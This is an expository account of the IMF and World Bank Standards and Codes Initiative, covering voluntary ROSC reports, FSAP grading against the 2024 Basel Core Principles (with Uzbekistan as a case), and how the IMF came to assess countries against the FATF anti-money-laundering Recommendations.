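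The table shows the list after that addition, with the number of reports completed by the end of 2002. The figures come from the IMF and World Bank's *International Standards* (2003).

| Policy area | Standard | Written by | Assessed by | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic data | Special Data Dissemination Standard or General Data Dissemination System | IMF | IMF | 32 |
| Fiscal transparency | Code of Good Practices on Fiscal Transparency | IMF | IMF | 54 |
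| Monetary and financial policy transparency | Monetary and Financial Policy Transparency Code | IMF | IMF and World Bank | 55 |
| Bank supervision | Basel Core Principles | Basel Committee | IMF and World Bank | 57 |
| Securities regulation | Objectives and Principles of Securities Regulation | International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) | IMF and World Bank | 31 |
| Insurance supervision | Insurance Supervisory Principles | International Association of Insurance Supervisors | IMF and World Bank | 33 |
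| Payment systems | Core Principles for Systemically Important Payment Systems | Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems | IMF and World Bank | 41 |
| AML/CFT | FATF Recommendations | FATF | IMF, World Bank, FATF and its regional bodies | Pilot under way |
| Corporate governance | Principles of Corporate Governance | OECD | World Bank | 22 |
| Accounting | International Accounting Standards | International Accounting Standards Board | World Bank | 12, with auditing |
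| Auditing | International Standards on Auditing | International Federation of Accountants | World Bank | Counted above |
| Insolvency and creditor rights | Principles and Guidelines on insolvency, alongside a UN legislative guide | World Bank and the UN Commission on International Trade Law | World Bank | 6 |

The IMF wrote three of the standards. The Boards put insolvency on the list before anyone had agreed on a standard for it. The World Bank was drafting its insolvency principles while a UN body worked on a separate guide, and the staffs were still trying to combine the two in 2003.

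The two institutions adopted the other eight standards from other bodies. Four came from bodies with limited membership: the Basel Committee, the FATF, the OECD and the central banks' payments committee. IOSCO had securities regulators from more than 100 countries as members, and the insurance association's membership was also broad. The accounting and auditing standards came from private expert bodies rather than governments. The Standards and Codes Initiative therefore spread more than the rules of a few rich countries, although that description fits the Basel and FATF standards well.

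Whoever writes a standard controls its wording. A committee of ministers representing the IMF's whole membership endorsed the fiscal code in April 1998. For the monetary code, the IMF consulted a group of central banks and several international organisations before its Board discussed a draft. The Board could amend either code, but it could only accept the Core Principles, leave them off its list or ask the Basel Committee to change them.

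### What recognition by a Board does

The IMF's Board recognised the standards as "useful to the operational work" of the IMF and World Bank. This recognition allowed staff to spend time and money assessing countries against the standards and to use the results in Article IV reviews. In January 2001 the IMF made the standards one of the criteria it used to choose among requests for technical assistance. A finance ministry that had never dealt with the Basel Committee could now hear about the committee's principles from an institution its country belonged to.

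Recognition left the standards voluntary, so a government can ignore the Core Principles without breaking the IMF's treaty. The IMF's legal department files the Board's conclusions on the initiative, including *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2017), under Article V, Section 2(b) of that treaty. The section also covers technical assistance, such as advice and training, which governments are equally free to decline.

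The Boards do not accept every proposed standard. In March 2001 they declined to add guidelines on managing public debt, which the IMF and World Bank had written themselves. Two years later, staff considered other standards, including ones on public governance, labour rights and multinational companies, and advised against adding any. They thought countries would struggle to agree on a broad governance code and that checking it would duplicate existing work. In 2011 the IMF's Board did add an area, crisis resolution and deposit insurance, after the global financial crisis exposed a gap. The list still has twelve areas because accounting and auditing now count as one.

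### Why the reports are voluntary

The G7 had asked the IMF to publish results for every member, but the Board let each country decide whether to have a ROSC and whether the IMF or World Bank may publish it. Staff show the country's authorities a draft, and the authorities can add their own views. The directors also wanted to avoid anything that looked like a country rating or a pass-fail test.

The directors disagreed about what should happen when a country did not volunteer for a ROSC. Staff proposed to use whatever other information they had, such as technical assistance reports, questionnaires or a country's own assessment once staff had checked it. Many directors objected that this would overburden surveillance and bring some standards closer to being obligatory. The Board still adopted the staff's plan "on balance". A government could therefore refuse a ROSC, but it could not stop IMF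 staff from discussing its standards in the next Article IV review.

The public could see only the reports that governments agreed to release. Of the 343 reports completed by the end of 2002, governments had allowed 243, or 71 percent, to be published. The rate was 64 percent for reports from the FSAP and 80 percent for the others.

Assessors need a government's cooperation to carry out an assessment and its consent to publish the results, which may also have softened the reports. When the IMF and World Bank surveyed the IMF staff who lead country visits, the staff wanted ROSCs to be clearer, and blunter about serious problems. A review of the reports concluded that about a quarter needed to be clearer. Some assessors replied that very blunt language would make it harder to persuade governments to fix the problems.

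### What developing countries objected to

Schneider, who worked at the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), set out the main objections in a 2002 paper for a conference in London. The paper is on the website of the G24, a group of developing countries that coordinate their positions at the IMF and World Bank. She extended the argument in a 2005 UNCTAD discussion paper, *Do Global Standards and Codes Prevent Financial Crises?* Both papers give her own views, not an official position of the G24 or UNCTAD, but IMF directors and officials from developing countries raised several of the same concerns.

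She argued that developing countries could not feel that the standards were theirs when they had so little part in writing them. They had been well represented in drafting the transparency codes, but much less so elsewhere, and the Forum gave them no full seats. In 2001 the directors answered that every member could shape the work through the Board's regular reviews of the list and of how assessments were done. This gave countries some influence over how the institutions used a standard, but none over its text. Two years later the staffs conceded that developing countries had played a limited part in formulating some standards. They wanted future revisions to consider countries at every stage of development, and pointed out that the Basel Committee was consulting many more countries on its new capital accord than it had on the first.

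Schneider also doubted that one set of rules could suit every country. She cited the economist Dani Rodrik, who had pointed out that rich countries prospered under quite different systems of corporate governance and finance. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor had found that imported laws often worked badly where local institutions did not support them. For example, a country might gain little from copying an insolvency code if it lacked independent judges, or from copying the securities principles if it lacked a working body of commercial law.

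The IMF and World Bank replied that they assessed countries only against the standards relevant to them. They did not write a securities or insurance report where the sector was small and posed no threat to stability. Some areas also had more than one level of standard. Countries that borrowed on international markets could subscribe to the demanding data standard, while others could join the General Data Dissemination System and improve their statistics gradually. But the IMF's directors also valued consistent definitions because these let investors compare countries, and every exception makes that harder. The reply is convincing for data, where two levels existed, but it does not address Pistor's point about courts and laws.

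The third complaint, from officials in developing countries, was that the standards were expensive or burdensome to put into practice. They asked the IMF and World Bank for more technical assistance and for advice on what to do first. Staff agreed that they needed to do more work on costs and benefits and on the order of reforms. Only a third of the ROSCs they reviewed ranked their recommendations by priority. About a quarter of the developing and transition countries that had completed a ROSC or an FSAP had received follow-up technical assistance. For the financial year 2003, the IMF expected to spend 72 staff years on the initiative, mostly on producing and updating reports. It projected 28 staff years of technical assistance chosen because of the standards. The IMF seems to have been putting more effort into finding weaknesses than into fixing them, though these figures leave out the World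 Bank's help.

Schneider also questioned how voluntary the standards were. In November 2001 Gordon Brown, the British finance minister and chairman of the IMF's ministerial committee, had said that following them should over time become a condition of IMF and World Bank support. The Boards never made this a general rule, and in 2001 the IMF's directors reaffirmed that both adopting a standard and being assessed against it would remain voluntary. But by 2005 Schneider saw conditions based on some of the codes "creeping into Fund programmes". The institutions' own account partly supports her. Staff wrote in 2003 that loan programmes included, "on a selective basis", reforms to fix weaknesses that ROSCs had found. For example, several recommendations from a 2001 report on Uruguay's fiscal transparency went into the country's next IMF programme.

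This pressure fell mainly on countries that needed to borrow. The Forum had hoped investors would reward compliance more widely, but their interest was uneven. In a survey of 36 financial institutions in Europe, New York and Canada, 58 percent used ROSCs directly to assess risk. The institutions surveyed in Japan and Britain generally did not. In 2017 staff still listed weak uptake by investors as one of the initiative's problems.

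### How many reports there have been, and what remains

The two institutions completed 260 reports between December 2000 and the end of 2002, about 125 a year, bringing the total to 343 reports on 89 economies. Financial subjects, including monetary and financial policy transparency, made up 63 percent of them. Fiscal transparency accounted for 16 percent, economic data for 9 percent and the World Bank's subjects for 12 percent. Participation was highest in Central and Eastern Europe and lowest in Asia, partly because some Asian governments wanted to improve their observance of the standards before being assessed.

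Staff already doubted that they could keep up this pace. The implicit goal was to assess most members in all twelve areas and keep every report up to date. In 2001 staff had estimated that each country would get, on average, four modules every seven to eight years. In 2003 they called the goal too ambitious and proposed concentrating on countries where a report would do the most for stability or development. They also planned to cut the number of standards covered in a typical FSAP to about three, not counting AML/CFT.

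The number of reports produced each year peaked in 2003 and then fell considerably, according to the IMF's 2011 review. The drop was particularly sharp for reports on fiscal transparency and data, as the IMF cut its staff and changed its priorities. The number of financial-sector reports fell less, although each FSAP produced fewer of them.

The IMF's *2017 Joint Review of the Standards and Codes Initiative* counts 1,676 reports for 177 countries by the end of 2016. This total includes detailed assessments, technical notes and newer kinds of fiscal report, so it is not directly comparable with the 343 ROSCs of 2002. Transparency reports, including those on monetary and financial policy, fell from 32 percent of output in 2002–06 to 8 percent in 2012–16, partly because the IMF was rewriting its own codes. Over the same period, the share of reports on the other financial standards rose from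 45 to 63 percent, and more of the work went to countries with systemically important financial sectors. Budget changes also reduced the World Bank's output.

The 2017 review moved most decisions about assessments to separate reviews of each policy area. Some of the bodies that write the standards had also begun to do more of their own checks. The Basel Committee, for example, now reviews whether its members have adopted its latest capital rules fully and consistently. IMF and World Bank staff worried that countries going through several of these assessments might be suffering from "assessment fatigue".

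The initiative still exists. The IMF's *Standards & Codes* (2025) lists twelve areas and says members can request ROSCs, with those on financial standards usually prepared during an FSAP. The World Bank's *ICR Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSCs)* (2026) describes its insolvency reports, which use a method from 2011, and says they are not a "grading" exercise. Assessors of bank supervision, however, give a grade for each of the Core Principles.

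## How a country's bank supervision is graded, step by step

Assessors usually award those grades during an FSAP, the joint IMF and World Bank examination that began in 1999. An FSAP goes deeper into banks and markets than an Article IV review but happens far less often. By 2021, 157 IMF members had gone through one, individually or as part of a regional exercise, according to the IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021).

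Since 2009, the IMF's part of an FSAP has had three elements. Staff assess the risks to the financial system, how the authorities oversee it, and what they could do if a bank failed (the safety net). Grading against the Basel Core Principles belongs to the second element, but many FSAPs omit the grading.

### From scoping to publication

Most countries take part only if they ask to, but the IMF requires it of those with systemically important financial sectors. Staff first decide what to examine. They consult the team that handles the country's Article IV review and draw up a risk assessment matrix, which sets out the main threats to the country's financial system. They then discuss the scope with the country's authorities.

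Staff choose between a full assessment against a standard and a shorter review of selected topics, which normally carries no grades. Oura, Eckhold and colleagues (2021), in their background paper on scope for the *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review*, recommend basing this choice on risk and using any recent full assessment. The World Bank's *Browse technical notes and DAR by topic* lists eight reports on bank regulation and supervision from the financial years 2021 to 2025. Five are full Core Principles assessments, including those of Kazakhstan, Panama and Uzbekistan. Georgia, South Africa and Eswatini had narrower technical notes.

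Before a full assessment, the country's supervisor assesses itself against every principle and sends the result to the assessors with the relevant laws and regulations, translated if necessary. The assessors then visit the country, where they need to meet the supervisor, ministries, bankers and auditors. Where the law allows, they also read the supervisor's confidential files on individual banks. If the authorities withhold something, the assessors should record this and say how it might affect the accuracy of the assessment.

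Other members of the team run stress tests. They assume a bad scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and estimate how much capital each large bank would have left at the end. In France's 2025 FSAP, for example, staff planned to test the seven largest banks for losses and shortages of cash. A stress test measures the banks' strength and does not grade the supervisor.

At the end of its last visit, the team gives the authorities an aide-memoire, a long, confidential document with all the team's recommendations. IMF staff then write the FSSA, a shorter report for the Executive Board, which discusses it together with the country's Article IV report. The FSSA now also includes the authorities' views, a change the directors welcomed in 2021.

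The IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)* describes publication of the FSSA as "presumed, but voluntary", meaning that the IMF expects to publish it but the government can refuse. The detailed assessment of supervision is a separate document and may appear later or not at all. Oman, for example, volunteered for an FSAP that was to include a full Core Principles assessment of its conventional banks. The Board discussed the findings in January 2026 (IMF 2026), but the World Bank's list has no detailed report on Oman.

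### Who does the work and what it costs

In advanced economies the IMF carries out FSAPs alone. In developing and emerging economies it works with the World Bank. Since a review in 2009, the IMF has been responsible for financial stability and the Bank for financial development, such as small firms' access to credit. They can visit at different times, as in Azerbaijan, where the World Bank did its part in 2022 and the IMF began its own in 2025. The two can also work together to assess a developing country against the Core Principles, as they did in Uzbekistan.

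The IMF conducts 12 to 14 FSAPs a year, at a cost of about 3 percent of its direct spending. The total cost has been broadly stable. Large, complex financial systems cost more to examine than small ones. At 13 a year, the IMF would need almost 15 years to examine each of its 191 members once. In practice it would need longer, because the countries that must take part are examined again every five or ten years.

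The share of spending is small partly because staff can limit the scope of an assessment. The share also leaves out the work national authorities do. A central bank has to write the self-assessment, collect documents and answer the assessors' questions, and a small one may have to take its best supervisors off their ordinary work to do so.

### The 2024 Core Principles and the four grades

Assessors now use the version of the Core Principles that took effect in April 2024. *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (Melo, Seal and Salomao, 2024) describes it as the first comprehensive update since 2012. A group that included supervisors from non-member countries, the IMF and the World Bank reviewed the text, and the Basel Committee approved it in February 2024. After this approval, supervisors from more than 90 jurisdictions attended the conference in Basel that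 endorsed the text, Conventus Law reported.

There are still 29 principles. The first 13 deal mainly with the supervisor's independence, its powers to license and inspect banks, and its willingness to penalise them. The other 16 cover what the supervisor should require of banks, from capital and bad loans to audits and the prevention of financial crime. The 2024 version puts more emphasis on climate-related risks, digital finance and banks' ability to keep operating through events such as cyberattacks.

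The Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) breaks the principles down into criteria. Essential criteria are the minimum for every country, while additional criteria are good practices that countries with more complex banks should aim for. For example, Principle 19 covers loans concentrated in a few borrowers. One of its essential criteria requires the supervisor to set prudent limits on how much a bank can lend to one borrower or group of connected borrowers. For banks that are not internationally active, an additional criterion sets the limit for a private borrower other than a bank at 25 percent of the lending bank's Tier 1 capital, which is its best-quality capital.

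By default, assessors consider only the essential criteria. A country can also ask them to comment on the additional criteria without affecting its grades, or it can volunteer to be graded on both sets.

For each principle, the assessors then choose one of four grades:

| Grade | When assessors give it |
|---|---|
| Compliant | The country meets all the essential criteria that apply to it, without significant deficiencies |
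| Largely compliant | There are only minor shortcomings, and the authority is clearly able and willing to correct them |
| Materially non-compliant | There are severe shortcomings, and supervision has clearly been ineffective or the authority may be unable to comply |
| Non-compliant | The country has not put the principle into practice in any substantive way, misses several essential criteria, or has manifestly ineffective supervision |

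Assessors can also mark a principle as not applicable, for instance if a country's banks barely engage in an activity and are unlikely to expand it. There is no grade between "largely compliant" and "materially non-compliant". The Committee acknowledges that the gap is wide and the choice can be difficult, but it wants assessors to choose one or the other.

The Committee recommends two assessors from outside the country, with strong backgrounds in supervision and different perspectives, so that each can check the other. They must examine what supervisors do as well as what the law allows. If a central bank has the power to fine banks, for example, the assessors must find out whether it has ever used that power. They also take the country's circumstances into account, so a country with several systemically important banks has to do more to earn "compliant" than one with a few small savings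 banks.

For this reason the Committee warns against comparing countries by counting their grades. It considers the commentary more important than the grade and says the assessments are not meant to rank supervisors. Still, 60 percent of national authorities in a 2019 IMF survey named the principle-by-principle assessments among the most useful parts of an FSAP, according to Oura and colleagues.

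### Two findings in Uzbekistan

The government of Uzbekistan, which has no seat on the Basel Committee, requested the country's first FSAP. The assessors did their work during a mission in November 2024, led by one person from the IMF and one from the World Bank. The central bank, which supervises the banks, asked them to use the new Core Principles, which were then seven months old. The IMF published the FSSA in June 2025 and the detailed assessment, which is more than 320 pages long, in August.

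The Central Bank of Uzbekistan later counted 4 principles graded "compliant" and 16 "largely compliant". The other nine did not reach these top two grades. Two of the weaknesses, on bad loans and on banking groups, show how assessors get from a criterion to a recommendation.

Principle 18 concerns loans that borrowers may not repay. One of its essential criteria is that the law or the supervisor defines when a loan is "non-performing". The definition should include loans more than 90 days overdue and loans impaired under the country's accounting rules. The IMF's *Republic of Uzbekistan* (2025) concludes that the central bank's criteria for non-performing loans "require tightening", because they leave out some loans that accountants already treat as impaired. At the end of 2023, 4.2 percent of loans were non-performing by the central bank's measure, while 7.8 percent were impaired by the international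 accounting measure.

The assessors found two more gaps under the same criterion. The central bank had no proper definition of a forborne loan, one whose terms a bank has eased because the borrower is in difficulty. It also let some troubled loans count as sound again without three months of regular payments. These details affect the capital ratio, as they did in Korea in 1998.

Principle 12 is about consolidated supervision, which means examining a bank together with the other companies in its group. A bank that looks healthy by itself may have a subsidiary with large losses, or may have moved its worst loans to a sister company. The assessors found that Uzbekistan's central bank "has not implemented consolidated supervision so far". Banks reported only on themselves, and the central bank could not demand information from other companies in their groups.

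This second weakness is hard to reconcile with either of the upper grades as the table defines them, because the central bank was not yet doing what the principle mainly requires. The gaps on bad loans are closer to the line between largely compliant and materially non-compliant, which is hard to draw. The central bank classified loans and collected figures on them, but its definitions missed many of the loans that mattered.

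The recommendations follow from these findings. The central bank should apply stricter criteria to bad loans. It should also issue a regulation for banking groups that specifies which companies to include and how to combine their accounts. It should then extend its capital and reporting requirements from single banks to groups, and judge whether other companies in a group could endanger the bank. The banking and central bank laws already cover the subject, so the central bank could start with a regulation.

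In response, President Shavkat Mirziyoyev chaired a presentation in December 2025 of a government plan to comply fully with all 29 principles in 2026, according to *Uzbekistan targets new reform program following IMF and World Bank assessment* (Ismailov, 2025). The Tashkent Times (2025) reported that the plan would also move commercial banks fully to international accounting standards. That change is relevant to the finding about bad loans but would not resolve it, because the central bank would still have to change its own definition of a non-performing loan.

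The target looks very ambitious. A central bank can write a regulation on banking groups in a few months, but assessors also want evidence that supervisors use it, which takes longer. The government is also using the grades in much the way the Basel Committee advises against, by aiming for a set number of principles rather than the most important improvements. Still, the assessment gave the president a numerical target to announce, and officials find such a target hard to ignore.

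Another weakness could slow both reforms. Under Uzbek law, the central bank must agree its regulations with the Chamber of Commerce and Industry, whose members include private banks. The Ministry of Justice can also refuse to register a regulation, for reasons ranging from grammar to "excessive" restrictions on businesses. Stricter rules on bad loans could meet resistance at either stage. The assessors saw this as a limit on the central bank's independence and advised changing how it adopts regulations, which it cannot do alone because the obstacle is in a law.

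### Whether an FSAP spreads the Basel capital accords

"Basel rules" can mean the Core Principles or the capital accords. An FSAP grades countries only on the Core Principles, which apply to all banks in all countries. The Basel Committee expects its members to apply its full framework, including the capital accords, to their internationally active banks.

| | Core Principles | Capital accords |
|---|---|---|
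| Main subject | The supervisor's powers and practice, and what it should require of banks | How much capital a bank must hold, and how to calculate it |
| Intended for | All banks in all countries | Internationally active banks in member countries |
| Who checks | Usually IMF and World Bank assessors | Experts from other Committee members |

The two overlap in Principle 16, on capital, which requires a supervisor to set capital requirements that reflect the risks banks take and to define capital by its ability to absorb losses. It does not oblige a country to adopt Basel II or Basel III. In the 2012 edition, the Committee stated that a country could comply with the Core Principles without adopting its capital accords. Assessors would hold a country to one of the accords only if the country had declared that it had adopted that accord voluntarily. A country with small domestic banks and simple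 capital rules could therefore earn a good grade, as long as the rules suited its risks and the supervisor enforced them.

Uzbekistan's central bank had declared that it had moved to Basel III, and the assessors compared its rules with that accord. Uzbek banks must hold total capital of 13 percent of risk-weighted assets, more than the 10.5 percent that Basel III generally requires once its standard buffer is included. On average they held 17.5 percent at the end of 2023. But the assessors found that Uzbekistan counted some weaker forms of capital. Basel III allows banks to count certain long-term debts as Tier 2, or second-quality, capital only if the debts turn into shares or lose their value when the bank gets into serious trouble. About a third of Tier 2 capital in Uzbekistan was debt that did not meet this condition.

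The assessors therefore criticised a country for not following Basel III closely enough, even though its required capital ratio was higher than Basel III's. The criticism was fair, because a high ratio protects depositors less if some of the capital cannot absorb losses. The case also shows how a voluntary choice can become a commitment. If a government tries to impress investors by announcing that it has adopted Basel III, assessors will then check whether it has.

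The Core Principles can also bring in parts of the wider Basel framework through cross-references. Principle 19, for example, requires limits on large loans by internationally active banks to be at least as strict as the applicable Basel standard. This puts pressure on countries that want to be financial centres, but little on countries whose banks operate only at home. FSAPs therefore spread some of the rules written for the Committee's own members, though much less directly than they spread the Core Principles.

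The Committee checks its members' capital rules separately, through the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, which began in 2012. Experts from other member countries compare a member's regulations with the Basel text, grade them using the same four grades, and publish their conclusions. In December 2014 they rated the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant" and those of the United States "largely compliant". The Committee cannot penalise a member for a poor result, so the main pressure comes from publication and from other members.

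A Basel Committee member can follow the capital accords and still have weak supervision. Switzerland, a Committee member and home to the former Credit Suisse, had a Core Principles assessment in 2025. The IMF's *Switzerland* (2025) describes "significant legal gaps" that hinder the Swiss bank supervisor.

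## How the IMF and World Bank came to assess countries against the FATF Recommendations

Bank supervision was already part of the IMF's work when its Board recognised the Basel Core Principles. Money laundering was harder to fit into that work because the FATF Recommendations deal with police, prosecutors and courts as well as banks, and because many IMF members disliked how the FATF was putting pressure on countries. The IMF and World Bank did not add the Recommendations to their list of standards until November 2002. In March 2004, they made assessing countries against the Recommendations a permanent part of their work.

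### Reluctance in 2000 and 2001

The FATF had 40 Recommendations at the time. About half overlapped with what supervisors of banks, insurers and securities firms already did, such as making sure banks knew who their customers were. The others covered measures such as confiscating the proceeds of crime, prosecuting launderers and helping foreign investigators.

The IMF's directors were willing to take on only the supervisory half. They first took this position in July 2000, in a discussion of offshore financial centres, according to the IMF and World Bank's *Enhancing Contributions To Combating Money Laundering* (2001). They thought measures against money laundering helped protect the financial system, but that the IMF should not assess law enforcement. That September, the IMF's ministerial committee asked the IMF and World Bank to work out their roles.

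The IMF Board discussed their answer on 13 April 2001. The directors generally agreed to recognise the 40 Recommendations as the appropriate standard, according to the IMF's public summary of the meeting. They also wanted more technical assistance and closer attention to money laundering in assessments of financial supervision. But most wanted to leave criminal enforcement to others, and they ruled out any IMF role in law enforcement.

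Several directors added that recognising the Recommendations did not mean endorsing how the FATF applied them. In June 2000 the FATF had published a list of 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", none of them FATF members, and added eight more in 2001. The Board would not let the FATF help prepare ROSCs, the reports on how well countries observe a standard, until the FATF applied the Recommendations uniformly, cooperatively and on a voluntary basis.

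### What changed after 11 September 2001

The attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001 made it urgent to stop terrorist financing. On 28 September the UN Security Council required every UN member to suppress it, and a month later the FATF adopted eight special recommendations on the subject. These and the FATF's forty existing recommendations became known as the "40+8".

By 5 November, an IMF task force had prepared *Intensified Fund Involvement in Anti-Money Laundering Work* (2001), which compares two approaches. The IMF could extend its work on financial supervision to cover terrorist financing, or it could also examine countries' laws and institutions and, where relevant, unsupervised financial businesses. The task force thought the broader approach matched the importance that governments now attached to the problem, but it warned of "mission creep". Under either approach, the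 IMF would leave law enforcement to others.

The task force also pointed out that terrorist financing differs from money laundering. A launderer hides the criminal origin of money, whereas a terrorist's backer may use honestly earned money to pay for a future crime. Customer checks can help a bank freeze a known terrorist's account, but they do little to identify an unknown terrorist whose money is clean. Supervisors could therefore do less about terrorist financing than about laundering, and police and intelligence agencies had to do more. Terrorist financing, which persuaded governments to widen the IMF's role, was further from the IMF's expertise than money laundering, which it had hesitated over in April.

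Ministers chose the broader approach on 17 November. *IMFC Urges Anti-Terrorist Financing Measures By Feb. 1* (2001), from the US government's International Information Programs, reports that the IMF's ministerial committee endorsed work on terrorist financing and on legal and institutional frameworks. The committee also urged member countries to have strict measures in place by 1 February 2002.

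### The bargain over the FATF's list

The IMF and World Bank still could not adopt the FATF's standard while the FATF was judging non-members by other rules. A joint staff paper of June 2002, the IMF and World Bank's *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2002), sets out where the listing exercise broke the rules for ROSCs:

| Rule for ROSCs | How the FATF made its list |
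|---|---|
| Assessors use the same method for every country | The FATF used one set of criteria for its members and another for non-members |
| Countries volunteer | The FATF did not ask countries whether they wanted to take part, and could recommend sanctions |
| Reports avoid pass-fail judgments | The FATF labelled a country cooperative or non-cooperative |
| A government can publish its reply with the report | Governments had no such right |

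These objections were about power as well as procedure. The FATF's members had exempted themselves from an exercise that could lead to sanctions against others. The IMF could not easily take part in it, because nearly all the countries concerned were IMF members.

The IMF and World Bank wanted the FATF's standard and its experts in criminal justice, and the FATF wanted to reach their wider membership. Of their 183 members at the time, 73 belonged neither to the FATF nor to any of its regional bodies. West and Central Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia had no regional body.

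In July 2002 staff put the terms to the two Boards in a second paper with the same main title, the IMF and World Bank's *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2002). The Boards would add the 40+8 to their list of standards if four conditions were met:

- The FATF's secretariat would finish a single assessment method, in consultation with IMF and World Bank staff.
- The FATF's members would endorse that method for their own evaluations as well as for those led by the IMF and World Bank.
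- The FATF would carry out its evaluations in line with the rules for ROSCs.
- The FATF would not begin another round of its non-cooperative countries exercise, at least during a twelve-month pilot.

The last concession only stopped the FATF from examining a new batch of countries. It did not remove countries already on the list or require the FATF to give up listing permanently. Jochen Sanio, the FATF's incoming president, had told the IMF's Board in June that the FATF had "no plans, at present, to undertake a further round". Even this pause depended on the IMF and World Bank adopting the common method and starting a programme of full assessments.

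The IMF's Board accepted the plan on 26 July and the World Bank's on 6 August. The IMF's *Summing Up by the Acting Chair* (2002) records that the directors insisted that all assessment procedures fit the "uniform, voluntary, and cooperative nature" of ROSCs. The FATF met the conditions in October, and the 40+8 formally joined the list on 15 November.

### How the pilot worked

The Boards allowed two kinds of assessment. The FATF or one of its regional bodies could evaluate a member without IMF or World Bank staff, or those staff could lead the assessment. Both kinds used the same method and produced the same kind of report, so a country did not need two assessments. IMF and World Bank staff checked that the FATF's reports had the right format and matched the detailed assessments behind them, but did not review the reports' conclusions.

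When the IMF and World Bank led an assessment, the Boards' doubts about law enforcement determined who did what:

| | Rules on paper | Capacity and results |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, insurers and securities firms | Staff | Staff |
| Other financial businesses, such as money changers | Staff | Staff if the business mattered to the economy and posed a significant laundering risk, otherwise outside experts |
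| Criminal justice | Staff | Outside experts |

IMF staff could therefore judge whether a country's law made money laundering a crime, but an outside expert had to judge whether prosecutors ever used that law. Governments that belonged to the FATF or its regional bodies supplied these experts and paid for them. IMF staff did not supervise the experts' work, and each report identified the sections the experts had written.

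The twelve-month pilot ended in October 2003. The IMF and World Bank's *Twelve-Month Pilot Program of Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2004) reviews assessments of 41 jurisdictions. The IMF led 20 of them, the World Bank led six, and the two led seven together. The FATF and its regional bodies started late and completed the other eight. The IMF and World Bank's 33 assessments covered 13 offshore centres, such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands, but also Britain, Japan, Bangladesh and Mozambique.

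Most of the jurisdictions did fairly well on the original Recommendations and worse on the eight new ones, often because they had not yet passed the necessary laws. Poorer countries had frequently adopted laws that they lacked the staff and training to enforce. The weakest part of the arrangement was its reliance on the outside experts to judge enforcement. Staff struggled to recruit them, especially for low-income countries, and some experts visited at a different time from the rest of the team. The quality of their work varied. Independent reviewers were supposed to check it, but nobody could find a reviewer for three developing countries.

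### Permanent status in 2004

By then the FATF had rewritten its standard. The 2003 version extended the rules to more businesses outside finance, including casinos, estate agents, lawyers and dealers in precious metals. Assessments would take longer and need more outside experts. The FATF's president asked the IMF and World Bank to take responsibility for the whole standard.

Staff gave the Boards three options: keep the division of labour and find outside money for the experts, take over the whole assessment with outside money, or take it over and pay for it themselves. The third option would cost the two institutions about $7.4 million a year for 20 assessments and the related technical assistance, before overheads. The IMF already devoted 26 staff years annually to the subject and expected that figure to double.

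The IMF's directors were divided when they met on 24 March 2004. According to the IMF (2004), many wanted to keep the existing limits because they feared that moving into law enforcement would damage the IMF's cooperative relations with its members. But the majority chose full responsibility, paid for from the institutions' own budgets. The Board also endorsed the new FATF standard and agreed that every FSAP should continue to include an assessment against it, whether by the IMF, the World Bank, the FATF or a regional body.

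The IMF and World Bank had made a permanent commitment, and in return the FATF conceded little more on its list than it had in 2002. Its president wrote in February 2004 that it had no plans "at present" for another round, which left it free to start one later. He added that FATF members kept the right to act against individual countries that did not apply the Recommendations sufficiently. Some IMF directors wanted the suspension of the listing exercise to remain a condition of joint work, and warned that the IMF would have to reconsider its cooperation if the exercise resumed.

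### Was money laundering the IMF's business?

The case for IMF involvement began with its purpose of promoting economic stability and growth. An unstable financial system endangers both, so the IMF had long examined how countries supervise their banks. Criminal money can damage a bank's reputation and weaken the financial system, and supervisors were already expected to guard against it under the Basel Core Principles. In that respect, assessing countries against the FATF Recommendations extended the IMF's existing work.

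Anything beyond supervision had to be macroeconomically relevant, meaning that it affected the economy as a whole. In the early assessments, staff asked whether a line of business was large enough to matter to the economy and whether launderers were likely to use it. Informal money-transfer services, for example, are economically important in only some countries. Life insurance often matters to an economy, but it poses much less risk where customers rarely pay in cash.

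Laundering in one country also harms others, and in April 2001 a number of directors wanted Article IV reviews to cover this harm even when laundering had no macroeconomic effect on the country under review. This spillover is probably the best reason for using an institution with nearly universal membership, because a government has little incentive to fix a problem when the harm falls on other countries.

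The evidence that financial abuse had large economic effects was thin. Staff conceded in 2001 that little was known about its scale, and said only that they could not rule out significant effects on individual countries. That was enough to justify asking questions in an Article IV review, but it was a weaker basis for a permanent programme covering every kind of business in the FATF's standard.

The critics who thought the IMF was overreaching included many of its own directors, and the staff's 2004 review gave them good arguments. IMF staff did not systematically assess countries' ability to enforce criminal laws in any other area, even tax administration, which was much closer to their expertise. The FATF had already revised its Recommendations twice in thirteen years. As regulation drove criminals into new businesses, the standard would probably expand again, and the IMF's work would expand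 with it.

The IMF may not legally exercise a member's sovereign powers, such as the power to prosecute. The majority reasonably argued that assessing whether prosecutors have enough staff, or how many cases they have brought, is different from prosecuting. Staff had not become involved in individual cases during the pilot. The World Bank reached a similar conclusion about its own charter and noted that it already worked on judicial reform and corruption.

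That shows more clearly that the IMF was allowed to do the work than that it should have done it. The IMF's own staff wrote that the expansion would draw it away from its aim to be a streamlined institution focused on its core expertise. The 2004 decision also removed the main limit on assessments. Under the pilot, staff examined how rules worked outside the regulated sectors only where the business mattered to the economy. Afterwards they were responsible for assessing casinos and jewellers even where these did not matter to the economy. The critics were therefore largely right that the test would stop applying once the IMF had adopted someone else's standard in full, although it still applied to Article IV reviews and loans.

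### Who carries out the assessments today

The IMF and World Bank now lead far fewer assessments than the 20 a year that staff planned for in 2004. The FATF and its regional bodies, whose members evaluate one another, do most of the assessments. The IMF's *2018 Review of the Fund's AML/CFT Strategy* suggests that IMF staff lead even fewer and put more effort into training other assessors and checking the quality and consistency of reports. This would bring the IMF closer to the limited role that the minority wanted in 2004, though the main aim would be to extend the IMF's reach, not to address doubts about its mandate.

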